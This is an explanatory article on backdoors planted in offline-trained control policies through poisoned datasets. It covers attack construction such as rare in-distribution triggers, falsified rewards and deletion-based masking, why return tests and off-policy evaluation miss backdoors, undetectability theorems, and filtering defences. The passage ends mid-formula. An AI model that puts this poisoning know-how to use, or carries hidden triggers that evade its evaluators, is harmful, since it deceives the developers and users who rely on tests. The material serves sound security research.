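# Detecting and removing backdoors in offline-trained policies, and why they persist

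## What is a backdoor in a policy trained from a fixed dataset?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. The network works as its developer expects on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network does something harmful that an attacker chose in advance. Most early research on backdoors dealt with image classifiers, where the harm is a wrong label. A network that controls a robot's legs or a car's steering is a harder case, because it makes hundreds of decisions in a row and each decision changes the situation for the next. A short burst of bad decisions can put the car off the road, and later good decisions will not undo the harm.

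Many developers train control networks on recordings that other people collected and published. Anyone who can alter part of those recordings can plant a backdoor in the networks trained on them, without breaking into the developers' systems.

### Learning to act from recordings

Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot used as a standard test, shows how such training works. At every time step, the sensors produce an observation of seventeen numbers, which give the positions, angles and velocities of the robot's parts. The state is the robot's actual situation, while the observation is what the sensors measure of it. In Walker2D the two are nearly the same, and the literature often calls both the "state". The controller then outputs an action, which consists of six torques, one for each hinge in the legs. The simulator returns the next state and a reward, which is higher the faster the robot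 walks forward. A transition is one such step, recorded as the state, action, reward and next state. A trajectory is the sequence of steps in one episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards. A good controller achieves a return of about 3,600 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

The policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard statement of the goal, which is to find the policy π with the highest expected return. A discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less in that return.

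J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Many algorithms get there by way of a value function, written Q(s, a). It is the return the robot can expect from now on if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side and moves its estimate of the left-hand side towards it. Actor-critic algorithms use two networks. The value network, or critic, estimates Q. The policy network, or actor, learns to choose actions for which the critic's estimate is high, and it is the only network that has to be installed on the robot.

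In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the robot gathers its own transitions by trying things out, which is expensive with real hardware and dangerous with cars or patients. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset that another policy collected, and it doesn't interact with the environment until training ends. The maximum in the equation above ranges over all actions, including torques never recorded in that state, whose values the value network can only extrapolate. If an estimate is too high, an online robot would try the action and fall over, and training would lower the estimate. In offline training, the robot never tries the action, so the error remains.

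Behavioural cloning sidesteps the problem. It ignores rewards altogether and trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's recorded action in each state, much as a classifier learns to reproduce labels. The main offline reinforcement learning algorithms do use rewards but keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and for that reason researchers call them conservative:

- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the estimated value of actions that lie outside the data.
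- BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) restricts the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action, and estimates from the recorded ones alone how good the better choices are.
- TD3+BC takes an established actor-critic algorithm, TD3, and adds a behavioural cloning term that pulls the policy towards the recorded action.

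These precautions protect against accidental gaps in the data. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also depend on the data supplier being honest.

### What the attacker wants, and why training picks it up

An attacker who poisons a dataset has two aims that pull against each other. Without the trigger, the policy should act like one trained on honest data, so that nobody becomes suspicious. With the trigger, it should act badly. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write the two conditions side by side. In slightly simplified notation, with x for an observation and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger inserted, they read:

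π_backdoor(x) ≈ π_clean(x)  and  π_backdoor(f(x)) ≈ π_target(f(x))

Two averages show how well an attack has worked. The clean return is the policy's average return without the trigger, and the triggered return is its average return with it. If the attacker wants a specific action, such as "accelerate", researchers can also report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered trials in which the policy takes that action. The poisoning rate is the share of the dataset that the attacker has altered or added.

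To poison a Walker2D record, an attacker takes a genuine transition, overwrites a few of the seventeen numbers in its state with the trigger's values, replaces the recorded torques with ones that would topple the robot, and enters a high reward. The high reward raises the right-hand side of the value equation, so the value network learns to assign high value to toppling torques in states that contain the trigger, and the policy learns to produce them there. Little in the dataset corrects this error, because the trigger seldom occurs outside the poisoned records and the algorithm can't try the torques and observe the robot falling. In all other states, the algorithm trains only on unaltered records, from which the policy learns to walk.

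A conservative algorithm, which stays close to the data, can still learn the bad action because that action appears in the data with the trigger. Zhao and colleagues argue that CQL's penalty still suppresses crude attacks, whose actions are far from any that a competent policy would have recorded. They built their own attack around bad actions that are close to the recorded ones.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a policy trained by behavioural cloning even though there are no rewards to falsify. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked a car-racing policy that sees an image and picks one of five actions. They left the recorded actions unchanged and drew a red square of 3×3 pixels in the corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the gas, or 2.31% of the dataset. The resulting policy drove about as well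 as one trained on untouched data, with a mean reward of 839 against 841. When shown the red square, it pressed the gas 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the unpoisoned policy.

### What a trigger can look like

A red square is easy to see in the frames, but other triggers are harder to spot, and this difference matters to a defender. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, drew the distinction that later work uses. A simple trigger is a pattern outside the set of observations that the environment can produce, and an in-distribution trigger is a pattern inside that set. One simple trigger, from *UNIDOOR* (2025), sets the cart's velocity to 100 in a pole-balancing task, which is far beyond anything that occurs in normal play, so a range check on each number would catch it.

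Ashcraft and Karra tested an in-distribution trigger in a small grid world where an agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger was a short line of lava squares that formed a cross with the main lava river, a layout the game can generate by itself. Their agent, which they trained online, reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the cross and went to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

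If such a pattern came up often, the policy would misbehave in ordinary use and the backdoor would be noticed. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, therefore add that the conditions must be "exceedingly rare" in nature. So an in-distribution trigger consists of values that could occur naturally but almost never occur together. For a walking robot, Zhao and colleagues choose one coordinate that normally varies with others, set it to a high but legitimate value (its 95th percentile), and leave the others unchanged. Because each value is within its normal range, a range check would not detect the unusual combination.

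Their experiments also show that a trigger made of common values can lower a policy's clean return. On Hopper, a one-legged relative of Walker2D, the CQL policy's clean return was 978 with a trigger that used median values, compared with 1,941 with the rare combination. They infer that the policy treated normal states as triggered ones.

### The threat model

The reference experiment on offline-trained policies is *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. It assumes an attacker who can alter a dataset and publish it, but who never sees the environment, the training run or the choice of algorithm. A developer downloads the data, trains a policy, perhaps trains it further on other data, tests it under normal conditions and deploys it. The attacker then presents the trigger. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an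 attacker with less control over the data, who is one of many contributors uploading trajectories to a pooled dataset.

In both versions, the attacker has to plant the rule and then get the trigger in front of the policy, and the second step may be harder. In a simulator, the attacker can do this by overwriting three velocity readings. On a real machine, as Wang and colleagues concede, it requires a printed marker in the camera's view, false GPS or lidar signals, or tampering with sensor channels, and a system with redundant sensors may reject readings that are physically inconsistent. The attacker may also control only some of the inputs. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies this problem with printed triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small real robot, where the attacker can change what the camera sees but not the robot's other readings.

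Wang and colleagues conclude that uploading data is the more dependable route for an attacker. That is a fair conclusion about planting a backdoor, but the backdoor does no harm until the policy observes the pattern that triggers it. A policy that steers by camera seems much more exposed to such patterns than one that reads only its own joint sensors. The simulator results below assume that the attacker can already get the pattern into the policy's observations.

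### The BAFFLE experiment

Gong and colleagues first needed to identify bad actions. Low-reward actions in a dataset are a poor guide because a reasonable policy usually collected the data, and even its worst actions are not disastrous. Lowering the reward of good actions does not work well either, because it teaches a policy to avoid them without teaching it any particular mistake. So they used an offline algorithm to train a policy on the same data to minimise the return. This policy's return on Walker2D was 137, compared with 3,596 for the best normally trained policy.

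They then replaced a random 10% of the records with poisoned ones. Each poisoned record combined the trigger, the failing policy's action and a reward at the 75th percentile of the dataset, high enough for training to favour the action but not high enough to stand out. For the three robot tasks, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values. For the driving task, Carla-Lane, it was a white patch covering less than 1% of the image. They trained policies on each of the four datasets with nine algorithms, including behavioural cloning, CQL, BCQ, IQL and TD3+BC, and averaged the returns over 100 test episodes.

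| Task | What the policy observes | Loss without the trigger | Loss with the trigger on one step in every 20 | Loss with the trigger for 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 9.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 17 numbers | 0.3% | 23.4% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 17 numbers | 3.0% | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 48×48 colour image | 0.7% | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| Average | | 3.4% | 27.4% | 57.3% |

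The percentages are relative decreases in a score that is zero for the policy trained to fail and one for the best clean policy. For example, with CQL on Walker2D, a trigger lasting twenty steps reduced the return from 3,507 to 1,656. This lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.44, a 54.9% decrease.

Twenty steps are a fiftieth of a full robot episode and about a tenth of a typical drive in Carla-Lane. The timing of the triggered steps mattered as much as their number. When Gong and colleagues spread the same twenty steps over a Walker2D episode, one in every fifty, the loss was 14.9%, compared with 64.7% when the steps were consecutive. Presumably a robot can recover from one bad set of torques but not from twenty in a row.

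Most of the damage the trigger does comes from the poisoned records, not from neural networks' general sensitivity to odd inputs. When Gong and colleagues showed the trigger to policies trained on clean data, those policies lost 3.3% on average, against 27.4% for poisoned policies under the same conditions. The trigger in this control appeared for only one step in every twenty, so the control did not measure how much a clean policy would lose over twenty disturbed steps in a row.

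All nine algorithms were vulnerable. Under the twenty-step trigger, the average loss of return ranged from 44.0% for SAC-off, an offline version of the soft actor-critic algorithm, to 65.3% for PLAS-P, which is built to choose actions like those in the data. SAC-off had barely learned the tasks, with a clean return of 496 on Hopper where several others passed 3,500, so its smaller loss isn't evidence of resistance. CQL did learn the robot tasks and still lost 49.5%. The driving results should also be read with caution. The nine poisoned policies had an average clean return of only 167, compared with 440 for the best clean policy, so several could hardly drive even without a trigger.

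Zhao and colleagues later repeated the BAFFLE attack to compare it with their own, and their results give more reason to be careful about the size of the effect. For CQL on Half-Cheetah with the trigger on every tenth step, they measured a return of 2,944, close to the 3,048 that Gong and colleagues had found. With the trigger on for twenty steps in a row, they measured 4,576, barely below the clean return of 4,695, whereas Gong and colleagues had found 1,710. Zhao and colleagues had a rival attack to promote, but it did only slightly more damage in that setting (4,371). On a different Hopper dataset, the BAFFLE poison cut CQL's clean return to 951, where a benign policy reaches about 2,000, and most developers would notice such a drop. Both teams found that poisoned records can plant a working backdoor, so that result looks secure. How much a given trigger lowers the return seems to depend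 heavily on the task and the set-up.

### Where a defender can act

A defence can step in at five points between the arrival of the data and the daily use of the policy.

| Point | What a defender can do there | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Verify where the records came from; search for suspicious ones and drop them | The dataset, and often a network trained on it or a sample of records known to be clean |
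| The training method | Train in such a way that a small group of records cannot steer the policy | Control over training, and some limit on how much the attacker could have altered |
| The finished policy | Search for the trigger; inspect or edit the network | The policy's weights, usually a clean environment to run it in, and for some methods the value network |
| Later training | Continue training on clean data, or by reinforcement learning in the environment | Clean data, or a clean environment that supplies rewards |
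| Operation | Clean the observations, watch the network's activations or outputs, override suspect actions | Recordings of operation without the trigger, and a safe action to fall back on |

Which of these are available depends on the defender. Vyas and colleagues assume the defender is a user who receives a finished policy, with its weights and the original unmodified environment, but lacks the resources to retrain. Yu and colleagues make a similar assumption. A developer who trains on outside data, by contrast, has the dataset, chooses the algorithm and keeps the value network if the algorithm has one (behavioural cloning does not). But the developer may not have a clean environment, since people often train offline because they lack a safe or affordable one. Trusted data may be just as scarce, since the developer needed outside data.

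The simplest check at the data stage is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Gong and colleagues recommend this check, which shows that a download matches what the publisher released but doesn't help if the publisher or a contributor poisoned the data. Searching the records for poisoned ones is harder. Two standard filters missed most of them in the BAFFLE robot tasks.

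Searching a finished policy for its trigger can require access to the environment. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the search as a planning problem, looking for the sequence of an opponent's moves that lowers the suspect policy's return the most. Testing each candidate sequence takes a run in the environment, and the stated aim is to use as few runs as possible. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, several earlier methods also look for abnormal rewards and then retrain the policy. Researchers developed most of these searches, and most run-time monitors, for policies trained online, so their results may not hold for offline-trained policies.

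Later training can weaken or strengthen a backdoor, though in the BAFFLE tests, further training on clean records left the triggered returns almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that retraining makes worse. The attacker uploads a second batch of records that carry the same trigger but show good actions, which largely masks the backdoor, and then asks for that batch to be deleted, as a privacy rule might allow. After the provider deleted the batch and retrained from scratch, the average loss from a ten-step trigger rose from about 10% to about a third, across two robot tasks and three algorithms. A provider that tested only before the deletion would have learned little about the retrained policy.

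Defences that run while the policy is in use come closest to needing only the policy itself. The method of Yu and colleagues requires no rewards, retraining or knowledge of the trigger. It compares the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions with their usual values and intervenes when they differ too much. However, someone must first establish the usual values from runs without the trigger.

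## Why does a backdoored policy pass a test of its average return?

Developers usually approve a policy by running it over several episodes and averaging the returns. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning customarily average 100 episodes, as Gong and colleagues did. This return-based acceptance test measures how a policy performs in ordinary conditions. A backdoor changes what the policy does in a few unusual conditions, so it has little effect on the average.

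### How far the average can move

Take a clean policy and a backdoored one that choose the same actions everywhere except in a set of triggered states. Suppose that an episode reaches one of those states with probability p, and that every return lies between 0 and G. Then the expected returns of the two policies satisfy

|J(π_clean) − J(π_backdoor)| ≤ p · G

The proof uses coupling, a technique from probability theory in which two random processes share the same random numbers. The two policies start from the same state and share the random numbers that decide every chance event. Until they reach a triggered state, they take the same actions, pass through the same states and collect the same rewards. If an episode never reaches a triggered state, both policies finish it with the same return. In the remaining episodes, a share p of the total, the policies may act differently, but their returns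 differ by at most G. Averaged over all episodes, the difference is therefore at most p times G.

The argument holds for any size of network and however bad the triggered behaviour is. An attacker can therefore keep the average return almost unchanged by choosing a rare trigger, without making the triggered behaviour less harmful. Because p is the probability that the trigger appears at least once in an episode, the trigger has to be very rare at each step. In a robot task with 1,000 steps per episode, p is at most 1 in 10,000 if the trigger state occurs once in ten million steps.

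Real backdoored policies also differ a little from clean ones in ordinary states. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) bounds this difference for an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights of a policy with one hidden layer. The smaller the altered weights, the harder it is to detect a change in return on trigger-free inputs. An attacker who only poisons data can't control the size of these weights directly.

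### How many episodes a test would need

Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000 and that the standard deviation of returns across episodes is 5% of the mean, both figures invented for this example. Suppose also that a triggered episode loses 63% of its return, roughly the loss that Gong and colleagues measured on Hopper with a twenty-step trigger. The backdoor then lowers the mean return by 0.0063%, or about 0.2 points for a policy that scores 3,500.

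The standard error of a test, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is 5% divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

| Episodes in the test | Chance of at least one triggered episode | Standard error of the average | Drop caused by the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0063% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.16% | 0.0063% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.029% | 0.0063% |
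| 2.4 million | almost 100% | 0.0032% | 0.0063% |

A 100-episode test will almost certainly miss the trigger, and the random error in its average is about eighty times as large as the drop the backdoor causes. After 30,000 episodes, the tester has probably seen the backdoor at work once, but the drop is still too small to detect in the average. The drop reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for calling a difference real, only at about 2.4 million episodes, and even then a test would miss it about half the time. This assumes that the tester knows exactly what a clean policy would score.

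A triggered episode's return lies more than twelve standard deviations below the mean, so a tester who looks at the worst episodes needs about one-eightieth as many episodes to detect the backdoor as one who looks at the average return. For this kind of failure, it is better to report the lowest returns than the average.

The advantage shrinks when ordinary episodes also go badly wrong. In a grid world with lava, Vyas and colleagues ran a benign and a backdoored agent for 1,000 trigger-free episodes each. Both scored about 95%, which suggests about 50 ordinary failures each. One more failure caused by a trigger would not stand out among them, so someone would have to replay the failed episodes to find the cause of each.

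A policy can pass every test episode and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^N. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after N episodes without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 episodes without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

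Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how many episodes random testing needs when a policy rarely fails. They trained simulated humanoids to stay on their feet. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so by the rule of three a tester would need some 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the fewer than 300,000 used in training. When they compared fifty versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never fell, and the test gave no way to choose among them. These humanoids had no backdoor, so random testing can miss ordinary rare failures too.

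### Searching for rare failures

Uesato and colleagues therefore looked for the failures on purpose. Their method uses importance sampling, which tries difficult situations more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for having done so:

estimated failure rate = average of c(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

Here x is a starting condition, such as the humanoid's initial posture or the shape of a race track. The value c(x) is 1 if the policy fails from x and 0 if it doesn't, P(x) is the probability of x in normal operation, and Q(x) is the probability that the tester picks x. A second network, trained to predict failures, identified the difficult conditions. The finished humanoid failed too rarely to provide examples, so this network was trained on earlier versions of the humanoid, which fell more often.

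A typical search found a fall within 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing, and a crash in simulated driving within 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

To use this method, however, the tester must define failure in advance and have both a set of starting conditions that includes the dangerous ones and weaker policies that fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues say the approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like those of the weaker policies.

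A backdoor probably violates that last condition. An early version of a poisoned walking policy falls more often because it walks badly, so its falls don't help identify which combination of sensor readings is the trigger. Offline training also makes failures harder to collect. Uesato and colleagues reused episodes from the humanoid's training, but an offline-trained policy has not acted before the test, so the developer would have to run its weaker versions in an environment just to collect failures.

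Older techniques for finding rare events, such as the cross-entropy method, search step by step towards failure. According to Uesato and colleagues, they work poorly when each episode yields only "failed" or "did not fail", because they need a score for how close the episode came to failure. A backdoored policy may give no useful score, because a robot that is one velocity reading away from the trigger may still walk well.

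### When only an attacker places the trigger

Unlike the triggers considered so far, many triggers have no chance of turning up by themselves. In one experiment with the video game Breakout, Vyas and colleagues used a missing tile in the wall of tiles as the trigger. The gap looks like a normal part of the game, but the rules never produce it. Here p is zero, and under the assumptions of the bound the two policies earn identical returns in every test episode.

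The worst episodes are then identical too, so looking at them no longer helps. The rule of three holds only under the conditions of the test, and an attacker who sticks a marker on a wall changes those conditions. Importance sampling has the same limit. Even if a tester tried the triggered state, its natural probability P(x) would be zero, so the formula would add nothing to the estimated failure rate. That is correct for estimating how often the policy fails by accident, but a developer worried about sabotage needs a different measure.

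A test could also measure something besides return. In safe reinforcement learning, the environment gives a cost as well as a reward, for instance each time a vehicle enters a hazardous area, and the policy must keep its average cost per episode below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in such policies. In one of its tasks, CarGoal, a simulated car has to reach a goal among eight hazards and five vases. The vases are normally placed at random, and the trigger is one particular arrangement of them. The attacker controlled the training instead of poisoning offline data, but the test results apply to the same question.

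| Policy in CarGoal (cost limit 25) | Reward without the trigger | Cost without the trigger | Reward with the trigger | Cost with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe policy | 19.15 | 20.06 | 18.40 | 20.08 |
| Backdoored policy | 16.85 | 16.66 | 26.56 | 46.80 |

Both policies come from the same safe learning algorithm, RCPO, which the attacker used as the model of good behaviour for the backdoored one. Without the trigger, an arrangement of vases chosen by the attacker, the backdoored policy had the lower cost, so a cost test would have ranked it higher. With the trigger, its cost nearly tripled while its reward rose by more than half, because the car drove straight through the hazards. The policy would therefore have passed a test of return alone even with the trigger present.

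A cost measure is therefore worth having, but it reveals the backdoor only if the trigger appears during the test. Guo and colleagues tried 45 combinations of task, algorithm and frequency of triggered episodes in training, and in 44 of them the average cost without the trigger stayed within the limit. Looking at single episodes would not have helped much either. The costs of trigger-free CarGoal episodes had a spread of about 22 around their average of 16.66, so one episode with a cost of 47 would not look very unusual.

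### Poisoning that a return test does catch

The bound assumed that the backdoored policy matches the clean one whenever the trigger is absent. Careless poisoning violates that assumption by lowering the return even without the trigger, and an average over a few episodes is then enough to detect it. In the replication by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the BAFFLE poison roughly halved CQL's return on Hopper without the trigger.

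Their own attack could fail in the same way. It normally alters 5% of the records, which left CQL with a clean return of 1,941 on Hopper. When they altered 10%, the return fell to 937. The same change lowered the clean return on Walker2D from 3,430 to 2,382, but barely affected it on Half-Cheetah (4,726 to 4,696). Hopper balances on one leg and falls easily, which may explain why small errors lowered its return so much. To pass a return test, an attacker therefore has to alter few records, which should make the backdoor harder to plant.

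The test is less likely to detect a backdoor on the sturdier robots, Walker2D and Half-Cheetah. In the same replication, CQL's clean returns on these robots under the BAFFLE attack were within 1% of its returns under the more careful attack.

A developer can detect a smaller loss only by knowing what the policy should have scored. With the 5% spread of the example above, a 100-episode test could easily measure a loss as small as BAFFLE's average of 3.4%. But the developer has no clean policy for comparison, because the only data at hand are poisoned. Scores also vary for reasons other than sabotage. With the BAFFLE poison and the IQL algorithm on the medium-quality Walker2D data, Gong and colleagues obtained a clean return of 1,629 and Zhao and colleagues 1,227. Since these results differ by a quarter on nominally the same experiment, a developer would have little reason to treat a 3% shortfall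 as evidence of sabotage.

### Estimating return from the dataset itself

All these tests need an environment to run the policy in. A developer without one can instead estimate the return from the recorded data, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. One family of methods fits a value function to the records and reads off the value of the policy's actions. Another re-weights the recorded trajectories, so that those the policy would have been likely to produce count for more:

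weight of a trajectory = product over its steps of π(a|s) / π_recorded(a|s)

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and the denominator is the probability that the policy that collected the data would take it. The estimated return is a weighted average of the recorded returns.

Evaluating a policy from a poisoned dataset can be worse than an ordinary test. The trigger occurs in the data, so the developer could in principle see the policy fail, but each poisoned record pairs the harmful action with a high reward. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the record also keeps the original next state, so the robot appears to have kept walking normally after the action. A value function fitted to these records will therefore rate the harmful action highly, as training did.

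Re-weighting goes wrong in a similar way. Poisoned records keep their full weight for the backdoored policy because their actions match its own. A clean policy would be unlikely to take those actions, so each poisoned step shrinks the weight of the whole trajectory. If an attacker replaces a random 10% of the records, a 1,000-step trajectory contains about a hundred such steps. The estimated return could then be higher for the backdoored policy than for a clean one.

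This is an argument, not an experimental finding. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, an attack on the estimates themselves. It assumes an attacker who knows the policy under evaluation and the estimation method, and makes small changes to the recorded states to push the estimate as far as possible from its original value. Altering 3% to 5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100% in Mountain Car, a simple driving task.

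No estimator was accurate on every task. In the HIV task, two methods that normalise their weights had errors well below 1%, while fitting a value function gave errors of 343% to 441%. In Mountain Car, fitting a value function gave an error of less than 0.1%, while the two normalised methods had errors of roughly 50% to 100%.

These results show that a small share of bad records can ruin an estimate, but they don't show how backdoor records would affect it. Lobo and colleagues chose each change for its effect on the estimate, and when they altered records at random, the error was small. Backdoor records fall between these cases. They weren't designed to mislead an evaluator, but they are far from random, because they all contain rewards for the actions that the backdoored policy has learned to take.

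Using a separate, trusted dataset would avoid the false rewards. But that dataset would also lack the trigger, so the estimate would be no better at detecting the backdoor than a test in the environment without the trigger.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

A test of average return is weak, and a better test might catch more backdoors. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors pass every practical test. In their setting, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, and the company secretly adds a backdoor.

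Their more general theorem applies when a customer can query the classifier but doesn't look inside it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography rests on the same assumption. The company can add to any classifier a component that treats part of every input as a digital signature of the rest, and changes the output if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

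Another theorem covers a customer who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. The resulting classifier is still impossible to tell from an honest one, but the proof covers only models in which the first layer of weights stays random and only the output layer learns. It also needs stronger assumptions, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding sparse patterns in noisy data are infeasible to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to more general networks that developers deliver in cryptographically scrambled form.

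Both theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues are about classifiers, but the signature argument seems to carry over to policies, because a test episode is a series of queries to the policy. If simulator episodes revealed a difference in return between the clean and backdoored policies, some observation in those episodes would have made the two act differently, and by the theorem nobody can feasibly find such an input. An attacker would still have to deliver the signature exactly through the policy's sensors. That may be possible for a policy that reads digital messages, but a camera's noise would probably destroy the signature.

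The theorems are less relevant to poisoned datasets because they require a malicious trainer who can build a component into the network or choose its random numbers. An attacker who only publishes records can do neither, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted through data poisoning are likely to be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of that intuition. Suppose the rule for recognising triggers enters the network only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure must then have learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn.

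Kaneko tested this on four language models, using rules over sequences of sixteen numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, attackers planted it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret key involving all sixteen numbers, neither group did better than guessing.

The result probably applies most directly to behavioural cloning, where the recorded actions serve as labels, though Kaneko did not test policies. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has examples marked as triggered or not. Test episodes without the trigger provide no triggered examples. A developer who trained on the poisoned dataset has every example the attacker used, but those examples are unmarked and mixed in with the honest records.

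## Can poisoned records be found in the dataset before training?

A developer who knew which records were poisoned could delete them and train on the rest. Several kinds of filter flag suspicious records for removal. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned records that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that finds no poison. They can compute these figures because they planted the poison themselves, but a developer with a suspect dataset can't.

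### Looking for unusual records

The simplest filters need only the data. An outlier test works out what is normal in the dataset and flags whatever is far from it. For single values, it might flag every velocity or reward more than three standard deviations from the average. For whole states, it can use the Mahalanobis distance d, which measures how unusual a combination of values is:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

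Here x is the recorded state, μ is the average state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each pair of readings varies together. If two joint velocities normally rise together, a state where only one is high has a large distance, even though each value is common by itself. For whole trajectories, an outlier test compares summaries such as the return, the episode length or the path of a robot's hand.

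Tests of single values miss the BAFFLE poison because its velocities are medians, which are not unusual, and its reward is not extreme. Tests of whole trajectories also miss it, because the attack picks records at random and so poisons every full-length trajectory to about the same degree, leaving none that stands out. With 10% of records poisoned, the chance that a trajectory of 1,000 steps contains no poison is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵.

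The published attack leaves one obvious trace, because all its poisoned records contain exactly the same three velocities and the same reward. In the Half-Cheetah dataset of one million records, 100,000 would share a reward identical to the last decimal place, while unpoisoned rewards should hardly ever repeat. Counting repeated values would find these records, though Gong and colleagues don't report such a count. It is worth running because it takes little computation, but an attacker could avoid it by varying the values slightly, probably without weakening the attack much. When Gong and colleagues added noise to the observations of trained policies, the average loss caused by the trigger barely changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%.

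Few researchers have run a general outlier detector on poisoned offline data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test of one, GradCon, on Walker2D with 5% of the data poisoned. GradCon is designed to flag records that produce unusual gradients in a trained network, but its results showed no significant difference between poisoned and clean records. The attack has no trigger and just makes the policy worse, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

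### Looking at a trained network's activations

Two better-known filters come from research on image classifiers. Both require the developer to train a network on the suspect data, then filter the data before the final training run. This first network is needed because raw data vary too much. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tried to separate poisoned images of handwritten digits from clean ones. They reached an F1 score of only 0.16 using the raw pixels, but almost 1 using the activations of a trained network. A network that has learned a backdoor must respond strongly to the trigger, because the trigger decides its output, and this makes the poisoned images easier to separate.

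Their filter is called activation clustering. Gong and colleagues applied it to policies in the following form:

1. Train a policy on the suspect dataset.
2. Feed it recorded observations and save the activations of its penultimate layer, the last one before the output.
3. Reduce the activations for each record to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
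4. Split the records into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
5. If one cluster holds less than 35% of the records, flag that cluster as poisoned.

The last step is needed because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes usually split into fairly equal halves, so a small cluster suggests poison. However, some clean classes split 70 to 30, and the 35% rule would flag those too. They got better results with a slower check, in which they trained a new network without the suspicious cluster and used it to classify the removed images. The new network mostly gave clean images their original labels and mostly assigned poisoned images to the class from which the attacker had taken them.

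Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same activations but give each record a score instead of splitting the records into groups:

score of record i = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here, hᵢ is the list of activations for record i, h̄ is the average over all records, and v is the top singular direction, along which the centred activations vary most. If the poisoned records all differ from the clean ones in a similar way, they add variance along one direction, and v will point roughly that way. The poisoned records then have the highest scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring records and retrains from scratch.

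Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method works:

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

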